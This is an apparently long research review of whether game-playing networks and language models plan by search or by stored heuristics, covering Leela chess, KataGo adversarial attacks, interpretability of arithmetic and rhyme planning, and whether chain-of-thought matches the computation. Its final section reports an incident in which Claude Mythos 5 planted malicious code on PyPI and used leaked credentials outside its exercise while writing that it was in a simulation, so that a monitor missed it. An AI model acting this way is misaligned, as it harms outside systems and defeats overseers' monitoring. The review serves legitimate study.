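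Sandmann and colleagues tested this on 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the one connection in layer 12 removed the move from first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 9.8 per cent when they cut the head's other 4,095 connections. Cutting a similar connection in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4 per cent. These figures are minimums, because information can also travel by other paths. Still, they directly tie the rejected solution to look-ahead in only a minority of the 8,648 puzzles, and heuristics may have produced the solution in many of the others.

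The training objective, which rewards matching the tree search rather than solving puzzles, does not seem to be at fault. When the researchers ran the search used in training on each forgotten puzzle, the correct move received 93.1 per cent of visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the policy towards the solution. Sandmann and colleagues think that the positions most likely never came up in training, and that the network extended a preference that works in ordinary games to positions where it fails.

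Steering may make the network favour sharp moves, whatever they lead to, which probably explains some of the 71.7 per cent, though not all of it. In 98.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a general preference for such moves would help. Steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than recover answers the network had already found. The researchers measured how well each of Stockfish's scoring terms distinguishes these types of move from others. Terms that did so better also recovered somewhat more forgotten puzzles (a correlation of 0.45), but three of the four safety terms worked clearly better than this relationship predicts.

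The error might instead lie in the look-ahead itself, if the late layers found what looked like a good reply to the sacrifice. The timing is some evidence against this, because in 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles the correct move still ranked top after the final layer's attention step. The remaining step processes each square separately, so it is unlikely to work out a new line, although it could act on a reply that earlier layers had found. Sandmann and colleagues cannot say exactly how the network implements its preference for safety, so a look-ahead error remains possible. They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but carried out the steering on only one network.

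### What the value function adds

In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the value function gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network plays. This comparison requires someone to make each move and run the network again on the new position, which amounts to a small search from outside. It therefore does not show that the network had already identified the correct move when it chose another.

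At the puzzle position itself, the value function gives an average chance of winning of only 21.6 per cent, against 63.0 per cent for solved puzzles. This low figure doesn't mean that it has separately judged the sacrifice to be bad. The value function learns to predict the result of games that the network's own policy helps to choose, so its estimate should roughly satisfy

$$V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\,V(s_m)$$

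where $s_m$ is the position after move $m$. On forgotten puzzles, the policy gives the correct move 16.9 per cent on average, and the position after it has a 75.7 per cent chance of winning. Multiplying these gives 12.8 percentage points. The other moves add about 10, for a total of 23.0, close to the 21.6 that the value function reports. Its estimate is low mainly because the policy will probably play something else.

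### From a plan to a move

Patching measures how much a mechanism contributes to a move, but the network's choice depends on the sum of all contributions. Suppose look-ahead adds 2 to the score of a sacrifice, a preference for safety subtracts 3, and the only alternative is a quiet move with a score of 0. The sacrifice then scores −1, which the network converts to a probability of 27 per cent. Without look-ahead, it would score −3, a probability of 5 per cent. Patching would correctly show that look-ahead has a large effect, but the network plays the quiet move either way.

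A researcher who finds a planning algorithm in a network and shows that it affects the output still can't infer that the network will act on its plan. The researcher also needs to know what else contributes to the choice, and how strongly, in the situation that matters. Jenner and colleagues' experiments could not have revealed this problem because they included only puzzles that the network solved.

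A wrong answer also does not show that a network lacks the ability to find the right one, since a modest change at a single layer recovered most of the forgotten puzzles. In safety testing, a model could therefore fail a test of some dangerous ability and later show that ability after a small change to the model or to how people use it.

Leela's own tree search is one such change. As Sandmann and colleagues describe, at each position in the tree it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

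$$Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N_a}$$

where $Q_a$ is the average value found so far beyond the move, $P_a$ is the policy's probability for it, $N_a$ is its number of visits, $N$ is the total for all moves from that position, and $c$ controls how much to explore. A low $P_a$ delays the first visit to a sacrifice. After that visit, the value function usually rates the resulting position highly, so $Q_a$ rises and the search returns to it. The researchers measured how many forgotten puzzles Leela solves with different amounts of search, using either the final policy or the one read from layer 13:

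| Positions searched | Solved with the final policy (%) | Solved with layer 13's policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| 8 | 53.7 | 75.3 |
| 32 | 78.3 | 86.4 |
| 128 | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| 800 | 97.8 | 98.6 |
| 2,048 | 99.1 | 99.3 |

The first row starts at zero because a forgotten puzzle is defined as one that the final policy gets wrong. A search of 2,048 positions corrects nearly all of these mistakes. Someone who tested only the complete program would hardly notice them, but they would return if a developer ran the network without search to save computing time.

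## Does a network trained to imitate a search engine hold up in unfamiliar positions?

Tree search solved nearly all the puzzles that Leela's network got wrong alone, but those puzzles still came from ordinary chess. To find out whether search generalises better than a network trained to imitate it, an experimenter would test both on positions unlike any in the network's training data. None of the available experiments compares a perfectly matched pair. The closest ones either test networks trained on Stockfish's evaluations or run a single game-playing network with different amounts of search.

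### Copying Stockfish

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of Stockfish's search a network could absorb. They took about 530 million positions from games on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move, which would have taken 24 years without running the calculations in parallel. The result was 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a particular move. A transformer with 270 million parameters then learned to predict these estimates. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move $a$ in the position $s$ and picks the move with the highest prediction:

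$$\hat{a}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\; \hat{Q}_\theta(s, a)$$

This approach is known as searchless chess because the program never tries out a sequence of moves. By the definition used here, it still performs a very shallow search, since it scores each candidate move separately and selects the best. The amortised part is the scoring, which replaces Stockfish's examination of thousands of continuations.

In a tournament between programs, the searchless program earned a rating of 2299, against 2711 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data. On the Elo scale used for these ratings, a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. The searchless program solved 95.4 per cent of a set of puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8 per cent. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so the network can't have been retrieving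 stored answers for most of them, though it could still have been using heuristics.

Stronger searchless networks have since appeared. *Chessformer* (2026) describes one with 191 million parameters that was trained to reproduce Leela's output and also works inside the full Leela program with tree search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) points out that such a network can reach unfamiliar positions even in ordinary games. Its training games came from a program that searched, but without search the network plays differently and less well, so its games lead to positions that the searching program seldom reached.

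### Extra queens and shuffled pieces

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, deliberately changed the positions. They trained a network of the same size on Ruoss and colleagues' positions, but had it output Stockfish's preferred move directly. This is a purer case of amortisation, because no part of the program compares candidate moves. The network also gets only one training example per position instead of about 30, which seems to be the main reason networks of this kind play less well.

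Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn has reached the far side of the board and become another piece. In these positions, a player had more pieces of some kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on such positions and on stranger ones, including some from Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on each player's back row into one of 960 arrangements. The program did not prevent the network from choosing an illegal move.

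| Test positions | Legal moves (%) | Same move as Stockfish (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0 | 22.8 |
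| Boards with 3–15 white knights and 2–4 white rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 |

The network's ability to follow the rules extended well beyond its training data. In the unfamiliar puzzles, its only illegal moves were four attempts to move a pinned piece, which would have exposed its own king to capture. It made legal moves in the other 338 puzzles with a pinned piece.

The quality of its moves is harder to judge from these figures. A puzzle has one good move, while a starting position has many, so even a strong player would often disagree with Stockfish there. In the Chess960 starting positions, the network's choice was among Stockfish's ten best moves 88.8 per cent of the time. A starting position has at most 20 legal moves, though, so choosing legal moves at random would score at least 50 per cent.

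In 695 of the 959 unfamiliar Chess960 positions, the network advanced the c-pawn or the d-pawn two squares, as players often do in ordinary chess. Stockfish did so in only 267. The network seems to have carried over an opening pattern from ordinary chess, whereas Stockfish's choices depended more on where the pieces stood.

The network did almost as well on unfamiliar puzzles as on ordinary ones, completely solving 54.7 per cent of the unfamiliar puzzles and 58.8 per cent of the ordinary ones. But solving puzzles is a poor guide to strength over a whole game. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a searchless network further on puzzles alone, it made the largest gains on tactical tests of any network in their study but lost roughly 260 Elo points in games.

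### Why the opponents matter

Mészáros and colleagues therefore had their network play whole games in standard chess, Chess960 and a more extreme variant called Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king. In each of the three, it played a tournament against five weakened search programs. For standard chess and Chess960, these were Stockfish at levels 0 to 4 out of 20, where lower levels add more noise to the choice of move. The network also played anyone who challenged it on Lichess.

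| | Standard | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in tournament of six | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Tournament score (%) | 61 | 36 | 15 |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Average rating of Lichess opponents | 1572 | 2041 | 1650 |
| Lichess games against people (%) | 14 | 57 | 76 |

In standard chess, the network ranked above Stockfish levels 0, 1 and 2. In Chess960 it ranked above only level 0, so shuffling the starting pieces hurt it more than the weakened search programs. To vary the Chess960 games, the researchers had full-strength Stockfish play the first ten moves for both sides. The network might have done even worse if it had played the openings itself.

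On Lichess, the network's rating hardly differed between the two games. Both results can be right, because a rating only measures a player against its opponents. If everyone who plays Chess960 loses as much skill as the network does, its rating stays the same. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this happened. Stockfish searches the same way whatever the starting position, but people rely heavily on memorised openings and familiar patterns, which are less useful when the pieces are shuffled.

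That explanation is plausible but untested, and the Lichess figures have other problems. The network played mostly other programs in standard chess and mostly people in Chess960. Its Chess960 opponents were also much stronger on average. A player rated 1571 should score about 6 per cent against an opponent rated 2041, yet the network scored 30 per cent over 100 games. Either its opponents' ratings varied widely, or its own rating was too low.

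In fast games on Lichess, the program built by Ruoss and colleagues earned a rating of 2895 against people but 2299 against other programs. They suggest that people resign losing positions that the program might have failed to win, that other programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that people and programs play each other too rarely for their ratings to be comparable.

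Elo ratings from separate tournaments cannot be subtracted to measure a change in strength. Mészáros and colleagues' network had a relative rating of 88 in the standard tournament and −110 in the Chess960 one, but the 198-point difference does not measure how much weaker it became. The ratings in each tournament average zero by design, so each figure gives only the network's distance from the average of those six players at that game. If all six had been another 500 points weaker at Chess960, their ratings there would have been the same.

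The network learned to imitate full-strength Stockfish, but these results compare it only with much weaker search programs. The results favour search in Chess960 but don't show how the network chooses its moves.

### When the goal changes

Horde changes Black's goal as well as the starting position. White still has to checkmate Black's king, but White has no king, so Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because its fixed objective is checkmate, so Mészáros and colleagues had to replace it with Fairy-Stockfish, a related program with built-in support for variants.

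The imitating network does not use an objective when it plays, so it could play Horde unchanged. It made the kinds of moves that Stockfish makes in standard chess, some of which, such as captures, also help in Horde. About 96 per cent of its moves were legal, and it won 76 of its 500 tournament games. The results table lists 31 of these wins as White and 45 as Black, but the paper's text attributes all 76 to Black.

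The network did better as Black, which had the new goal, than as White, which had the usual one. This is weak evidence that it adapted to the goal, because Black also won 61 per cent of the games that the Fairy-Stockfish programs played against one another. Neither the network's training nor its input contained any information about the new way to win.

A fixed objective can make a search program useless where an imitator can still win some games. With the right objective, a search program does far better, and every level of Fairy-Stockfish, even the weakest, finished above the network. Ordinary Stockfish never played in the Horde tournament, so the tournament did not measure how a search program performs when it competently pursues the wrong goal.

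### One network, with and without search

A fairer comparison uses the same network with and without search. In ordinary chess, search helps a great deal. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Leela's policy network was rated 2292 without search and 2858 with 400 simulations per move.

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in chess and Chess960 in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. Their 2.7-billion-parameter transformer estimates the value of each move. It can play on those estimates alone or guide a Monte Carlo tree search. When it guides the search, it also works out the legal moves and the positions they lead to. It does this reliably even on randomly generated boards that would never occur in a real game, where 99.6 per cent of its chosen moves were legal. Ruoss and colleagues' program played in the same tournaments. Differences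 within a tournament are meaningful, so the table gives each program's lead over Schultz and colleagues' network without search.

| Program | Chess (Elo) | Chess960 (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Schultz and colleagues, 2,000 simulations | +340 | +324 |
| Schultz and colleagues, 100 simulations | +68 | +99 |
| Ruoss and colleagues | +3 | −70 |

Schultz and colleagues trained their network on Chess960, so their finding that search helped about as much there as in chess does not show whether it would help in unfamiliar positions. Ruoss and colleagues' network was not trained on Chess960. It was level with the newer network in chess but 70 points behind in Chess960, and Schultz and colleagues think the difference in training may be the reason. The networks also differ in size and design. A cleaner test would be to add tree search to Ruoss and colleagues' network and check whether the gap in Chess960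 closed.

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested MuZero on unfamiliar tasks. MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero that learns to predict the consequences of its actions instead of being given the rules. The researchers trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man, then tested them on mazes of a different kind. Search with the learned model helped very slightly, up to 125 simulations per move. With more simulations, performance fell sharply because errors in the model's predictions build up over longer sequences of moves.

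Search helped more when an exact simulator replaced the learned model, especially for agents trained on few mazes. But performance levelled off well below what an agent could achieve by training on the new mazes, and it started to fall at 3,125 simulations. Because the simulator was always right about where moves led, the remaining errors had to come from the policy and the value function, which had learned only from the old mazes.

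Another of their experiments shows how search can make such errors worse. On familiar tasks, they replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which considers every move equally instead of favouring those that the policy recommends. Performance collapsed even with the exact simulator. Suppose the policy's preferred move is worth 0.6 and the value function estimates it correctly. Four other moves are each worth 0.2, but the value function had little training on the positions they lead to and rates one of them at 0.7. The policy alone would play the good move, but a search that compares all five estimates picks the overrated one. The more unfamiliar moves the search considers, the more likely it is to find an overestimate.

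Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning alone does not produce strong generalisation. To generalise, their agents needed a policy and a value function that already worked in the new setting, and it was unclear how much search would add to these.

### Go programs under attack

Unfamiliar positions are most dangerous when an opponent seeks them out. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program of AlphaZero's type. These programs lost even to amateurs, but they could steer KataGo into positions it badly misjudged. The researchers could also vary how many simulations, or visits, KataGo used for each move.

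The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The attack worked in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo used its network without search, but it had stopped working by 32 visits of search per move, even when the attacker took that search into account. The mistake leads to defeat almost at once, so a small search finds the loss.

The second attack led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captured. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, it still won about 97 per cent. It won 82 per cent at a million visits and 72 per cent at ten million, with only 50 games played at each of these two settings. Ten million visits can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

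The way tree search uses its value function helps to explain why the second weakness lasts. The search values a move by averaging the estimates $v(s_i)$ from the $N$ simulations that begin with it. Suppose each estimate equals the true value $v^\star(s_i)$ plus an error $b$ shared by all the positions and a separate random error $\varepsilon_i$. The average is then

$$Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v^\star(s_i) \;+\; b \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \varepsilon_i$$

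More simulations shrink the last term towards zero but leave $b$ unchanged. In games it lost, KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99 per cent confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Nearly every position in its search therefore had the same large error. Only simulations that reached the capture could correct this error, and they had to do so while KataGo could still save the stones.

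By contrast, in the chess puzzles that Leela's network solved and then rejected, the error was mainly in the policy, so a search only had to try the winning move. Search is good at correcting a policy that overlooks a move, but it repeats a mistake that the value function makes throughout the positions being searched.

KataGo's developer responded to the attacks by including such positions in its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against the improved versions. They also built a defended version of their own through nine rounds, in each of which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then adapted. All the attacks in this table target ring-shaped groups:

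| Version of KataGo | Attacker's wins with less search | Attacker's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million visits |
| December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 visits | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds, final attacker | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |

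Extra search nearly eliminated one attack but only weakened the others. As a baseline for how much extra search should help, Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly each program improves with more search against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. The defended programs improved much more slowly against the strongest attackers than against these copies.

The defences were similarly limited. KataGo learned to beat almost any attacker it had trained against, but new attackers won with rings of a slightly different size or shape. People find all these variations about equally easy to defend against, so the network evidently had not learned the general idea that a person would learn.

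KataGo's developer had suggested that the fault lay in its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board and might misjudge large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a transformer instead. An attacker adapted to that program won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers now think self-play is a likely cause, since a program that trains only against itself always faces an opponent with the same weaknesses.

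## Do language models search internally or rely on stored heuristics?

Unlike the game programs, a language model has no separate search procedure that an experimenter could switch off. It produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token takes one forward pass, a single run through the layers. The model could compare candidates inside a pass, where nobody can read them directly, or write them out in a chain of thought. It might do one well and the other badly, so the evidence for each has to be considered separately.

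### Recalling facts

Pythia 2.8B, a language model released for research, can correctly name the sports of 1,500 athletes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used ablation to trace this ability to five layers, with about 50,000 units, that take in an athlete's name and return the sport. The team could not break down the computation inside those layers into steps that a person could follow.

The team argues that we should expect this from pure memorisation. In long addition, a carried digit is a meaningful intermediate result because the same carry occurs in many different sums. Facts about athletes have little of this shared structure. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers does not help anyone work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. The network preserves some properties that many names share, such as the first name George, but these are of little use for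 identifying the sport.

Each unit can instead act as a small table with a number for every athlete. Suppose one unit adds 3 to the basketball score for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, a baseball player. A second unit adds 1 for James and −4 for Judge. The totals, 4 for James and −3 for Judge, give the right answers, but neither unit represents anything beyond its own list of numbers.

As the team points out, anyone can describe any network this way for a finite list of inputs, so the description is not evidence of lookup. The failure to find readable steps is not evidence either, since a better method might find some. The main reason to call this lookup is that no general rule could supply most of the answers. The task is not quite pure lookup, though, because the last part of a name predicts the sport somewhat better than guessing does. The team compares such tasks to forming English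 plurals, where adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be memorised.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Small transformers trained only on modular addition can learn a compact algorithm for it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a less orderly method in four general language models. They gave the models short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token. Most of their detailed results concern Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has single tokens for the numbers from 0 to 1,000.

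They first used activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic. When they kept those parts and replaced everything else with its average activation, the model retained 96 per cent of its performance, measured by the score of the right answer. They then examined individual units. The output of a layer of these units is

$$\text{output} = \sum_n h_n \mathbf{v}_n$$

where $h_n$ is how strongly unit $n$ responds to the prompt, and $\mathbf{v}_n$ is a fixed list of numbers that can raise the scores of particular answers. One unit responds strongly to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

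A few such rules can single out an answer. Suppose one rule favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 satisfies the third. Each real unit raises the right answer's score only slightly, but together they give it the highest total.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to rules of this kind. About half a million sums of two whole numbers have a total of 1,000 or less, so each of these units must serve many sums rather than store only one.

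Two ablation experiments tested whether the model depends on the rules. In the first, removing all the units for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on prompts where the rule applied. Accuracy fell less on prompts where the rule did not apply. In the second, the researchers used each prompt's numbers to predict which rules the model would rely on, then removed units belonging to those rules. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of units belonging to other rules.

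Prompts that the model got wrong had more applicable units than prompts it got right, but those units added slightly less in total to the right answer's score. So the errors came from rules that were too weak or failed to respond when they should have, not from a lack of rules.

The researchers also examined copies of another model, Pythia 6.9B, saved during training, and found that the rules had built up gradually. They saw no sign of a different method earlier, so the training did not resemble grokking, in which one mechanism replaces another. Their evidence supports stored heuristics over both a complete table and a single compact algorithm. The evidence applies to models that treat a number such as 226 as one token. A model that reads separate digits might learn something closer to long addition.

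Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a more structured method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how it adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the total, while another retrieves the last digit of 6 + 9. Combining the two gives 95. The second path is a small lookup table, like the single-digit sums in long addition, and works for any numbers ending in 6 and 9. Neither model searches, because neither compares candidate totals.

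### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Looking ahead is useful in writing poetry, because a line that must end in a certain sound is easier to write if the last word is already chosen. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found activity representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they inserted activity representing "green", the line ended with "green", although it does not rhyme.

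The intervention changed the middle of the line as well as its last word. Researchers call the effect on the middle backward planning, because the model works back from the ending to the words that lead up to it. Forward planning means only that the model represents an ending in advance and that this affects which ending it writes.

Later studies disagree about how common such planning is. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme from one sound to another, they took the average activations $\bar{x}$ for first lines ending in each sound and added the difference, slightly enlarged, at one position near the end of the first line:

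$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}})$$

This changed the rhymes across the models. In one example, the ending "where true joy will sing" became "bathed in a golden light". The researchers also removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked each model to complete what was left. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in models of this kind. However, a first line ending in "night" might lead to a second line about light because of its subject, and the completion test does not rule this out.

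In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked more closely at where the rhyme is stored. In the larger models, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. But when Ma and Rui patched in activations from a line with a different rhyme, only one model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, changed its rhyme to match. At the most effective layer, this happened in 63 per cent of attempts, though these used only five pairs of prompts. The other models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, did not use the rhyme information at the line break and instead kept referring back to the last word of the first line while they wrote the second.

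Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues could often change the rhyme by altering activations at the last word of the first line. The same alteration would also change the rhyme in a model that only looks back at that word when producing the rhyme, without having chosen an ending in advance.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, required evidence of both forward and backward planning before concluding that a model plans. They tested Qwen 3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" before "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an", while the smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model already represented "accountant" when it chose the article, and suppressing that representation made "an" less likely.

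Couplets gave a different result. Changing the representation of the rhyme changed the ending in the larger Qwen models, which is forward planning. But the words the models wrote before the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words did. The models usually began the line without much of a plan and retrieved the rhyme near the end. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training might not encourage longer plans because the model predicts each next token of an existing text. Even if it would have chosen a bad word, the text supplies the right one before the next prediction. Reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own words, might encourage more planning.

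Evidence about larger recent models is thinner. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for translating activations into readable sentences. Applied to Claude Opus 4.6, the method indicated that the model was planning to end the carrot couplet with "rabbit". The couplet had been public for about a year by then, so the model might have been remembering the ending if it had read about it.

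These experiments support look-ahead in some models but provide less evidence of search. Claude 3.5 Haiku could end its line with either "rabbit" or "habit", and suppressing one word led it to use the other. That would also happen if the model had a ranked list of words that rhyme with "grab it", without working out which would make the better line.

### Searching a graph in one pass

A task that requires search gives a clearer test. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find routes through networks of points joined by one-way links. Given the links, a start and a goal, the transformer had to name, in a single pass, the next point on a route to the goal. Finding a proof in simple logic is the same problem, with statements as the points and "if this, then that" rules as the links.

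What the transformers learned depended heavily on their training examples. In randomly generated networks, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a transformer trained on these did badly when it had to look five steps ahead. The researchers then generated examples where simple shortcuts did not help, with long and short look-ahead needed equally often. A six-layer transformer trained on these was almost always right on new networks, including randomly generated ones.

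Saparov and colleagues traced the transformer's method by changing individual attention weights and inputs. For each point, the transformer stores a set of other points reachable from it. Each layer merges sets that overlap. If point 3 is reachable from point 1, and point 5 from point 3, the next layer records that 5 is reachable from 1. A set can double in size at every layer, so a few layers can cover a long route. This method accounted for almost all the examples they analysed in the trained transformers, and they did not find it in an untrained one.

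This fits the definition of search reasonably well, because the possible next points are the candidates and reaching the goal is the criterion. The transformer works out what is reachable from every point at once, unlike a person trying one route after another.

The method had similar limits to the Sokoban network. A transformer trained to look up to 12 steps ahead also managed 13 and 14, but no more. It had more layers than its training examples required, so it could solve them without learning to merge the largest sets available. Transformers of a fixed size became less likely to learn the task as the networks of points grew, and adding parameters did not reliably help. Saparov and colleagues conclude that making models bigger will probably not give them robust search. But their transformers were tiny compared with language models, and the researchers allow that much larger ones or a different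 kind of training might succeed.

### Searching in writing

Writing out intermediate results removes some of the constraints on search inside a pass. To evaluate ten candidates at the same position in one pass, a model needs ten copies of the evaluation circuit, because it can't send new values back through the same layer. If it writes the candidates down, it can use the same circuit on each in turn and refer back to the results. Writing also allows more steps, as it did for the regression transformers.

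Saparov and colleagues tested this on the same kind of problem. They trained transformers on depth-first search, which follows one route until it gets stuck, then backs up to the last point with an untried branch. Each input included the points visited so far, and the transformer had to give the next one. Three layers were enough for networks of points of every size they tried, whereas searching in a single pass needs more layers for longer routes. Learning still became harder as the networks of points grew. Larger transformers needed fewer examples to learn the task, but more computation in total.

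Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, give a mathematical account of what writing and extra layers each contribute. They prove that two layers are enough to carry out depth-first search in writing, while a single layer would have to be far wider to do so on densely linked networks. With $k$ layers, where $k$ is at least 3, a transformer can also check within each pass whether the goal lies within

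$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps. That is 2 steps for three layers, 9 for six and 129 for ten. A model that sees further ahead before each written step can avoid some dead ends, so the two kinds of search can work together.

They also prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from written examples and apply it to new networks of points. This is consistent with the difficulties Saparov and colleagues met, because the proof assumes a specially designed set of examples and an idealised form of gradient descent. The transformer's width also has to grow with the number of points.

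In both studies, the researchers trained transformers to write out a known search procedure. They compared search within a forward pass with written search, which does not show how either would compare with stored heuristics. The comparison also gives little evidence of how reliably a large language model searches when it chooses what to write.

### When the writing differs from the computation

When a model writes out its search, people and automated monitors can read it. They may see which options the model considered, which it rejected and what reasons it gave. If the model acts on a computer, they may see it considering a harmful step before it takes one. Researchers need methods such as probing and patching to get comparable information about a choice made inside a single forward pass.

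The written record is useful only if writing it affects the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which was not the method they had found inside it. It had presumably learned that explanation from text written by people. The model gave the explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer.

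A model may have picked its final answer before it writes a chain of thought. Maar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models then often wrote reasoning that justified it. Newer models trained to reason in writing do this too. One reader of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's short account of its 2025 studies, compared this to the way a model writes rhymes, since it can pick a number and write a calculation that leads to it, just as it picks a final word and writes a line that leads to it. In such cases the model is searching, if at all, only for steps that lead to the answer it has picked, even though the text looks like a search for the answer itself.

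Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning determines its actions by editing the reasoning, or the evidence it is based on, and having the model continue. If the written conclusions change but the actions do not, the conclusions probably did not determine the actions.

### Claude models on the real internet

Anthropic used this test after its models broke into real computer systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents, the most worrying of which involved Claude Mythos 5. In a security exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access.

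Mythos 5 tried to attack its target by planting malicious code in PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed, and waiting for the target to install it. After failing to get a phone number to register an email account, it used a free disposable email service. Fifteen outside systems installed the code, probably all belonging to security companies that check new software. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter the company's database.

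Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for only about 1 per cent. When Anthropic tested an automated monitor on the record afterwards, the monitor accepted the model's written reasoning and so missed the incident.

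Training could have given the model a habit of continuing whatever it has started. Or the model could have been pursuing the task deliberately, choosing each step because it might lead to the flag. A habit should depend on what the model has just been doing and respond slowly to new information about consequences. If the pursuit was deliberate, the model should look for another method when it learns that its current one won't serve its goal.

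Anthropic replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. Like the rats that kept pressing a lever for food that now made them ill, the model carried on despite the new information. But a model deliberately pursuing the flag without caring about harm would also have carried on. In five places during the incident, Mythos 5 had noted that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real.

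Another test gives better evidence of habit. Anthropic inserted a reminder that the model must not touch any system outside its task. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next action, the model stopped in 90 per cent of replays. With one, two or three of its own turns in between, it stopped in 55, 45 and 40 per cent. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". If the model had adopted the rule as a condition on its plans, three turns should have made little difference. However, those turns also put the reminder further back in the text, so the drop could be due to distance, the model's own actions, or both.

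The model's responses to clearer information look more deliberate. With one added line stating that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded its code by the original route, and in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so instead. A habit of repeating particular actions would not produce this switch, but a more general learned habit of looking for alternatives might.

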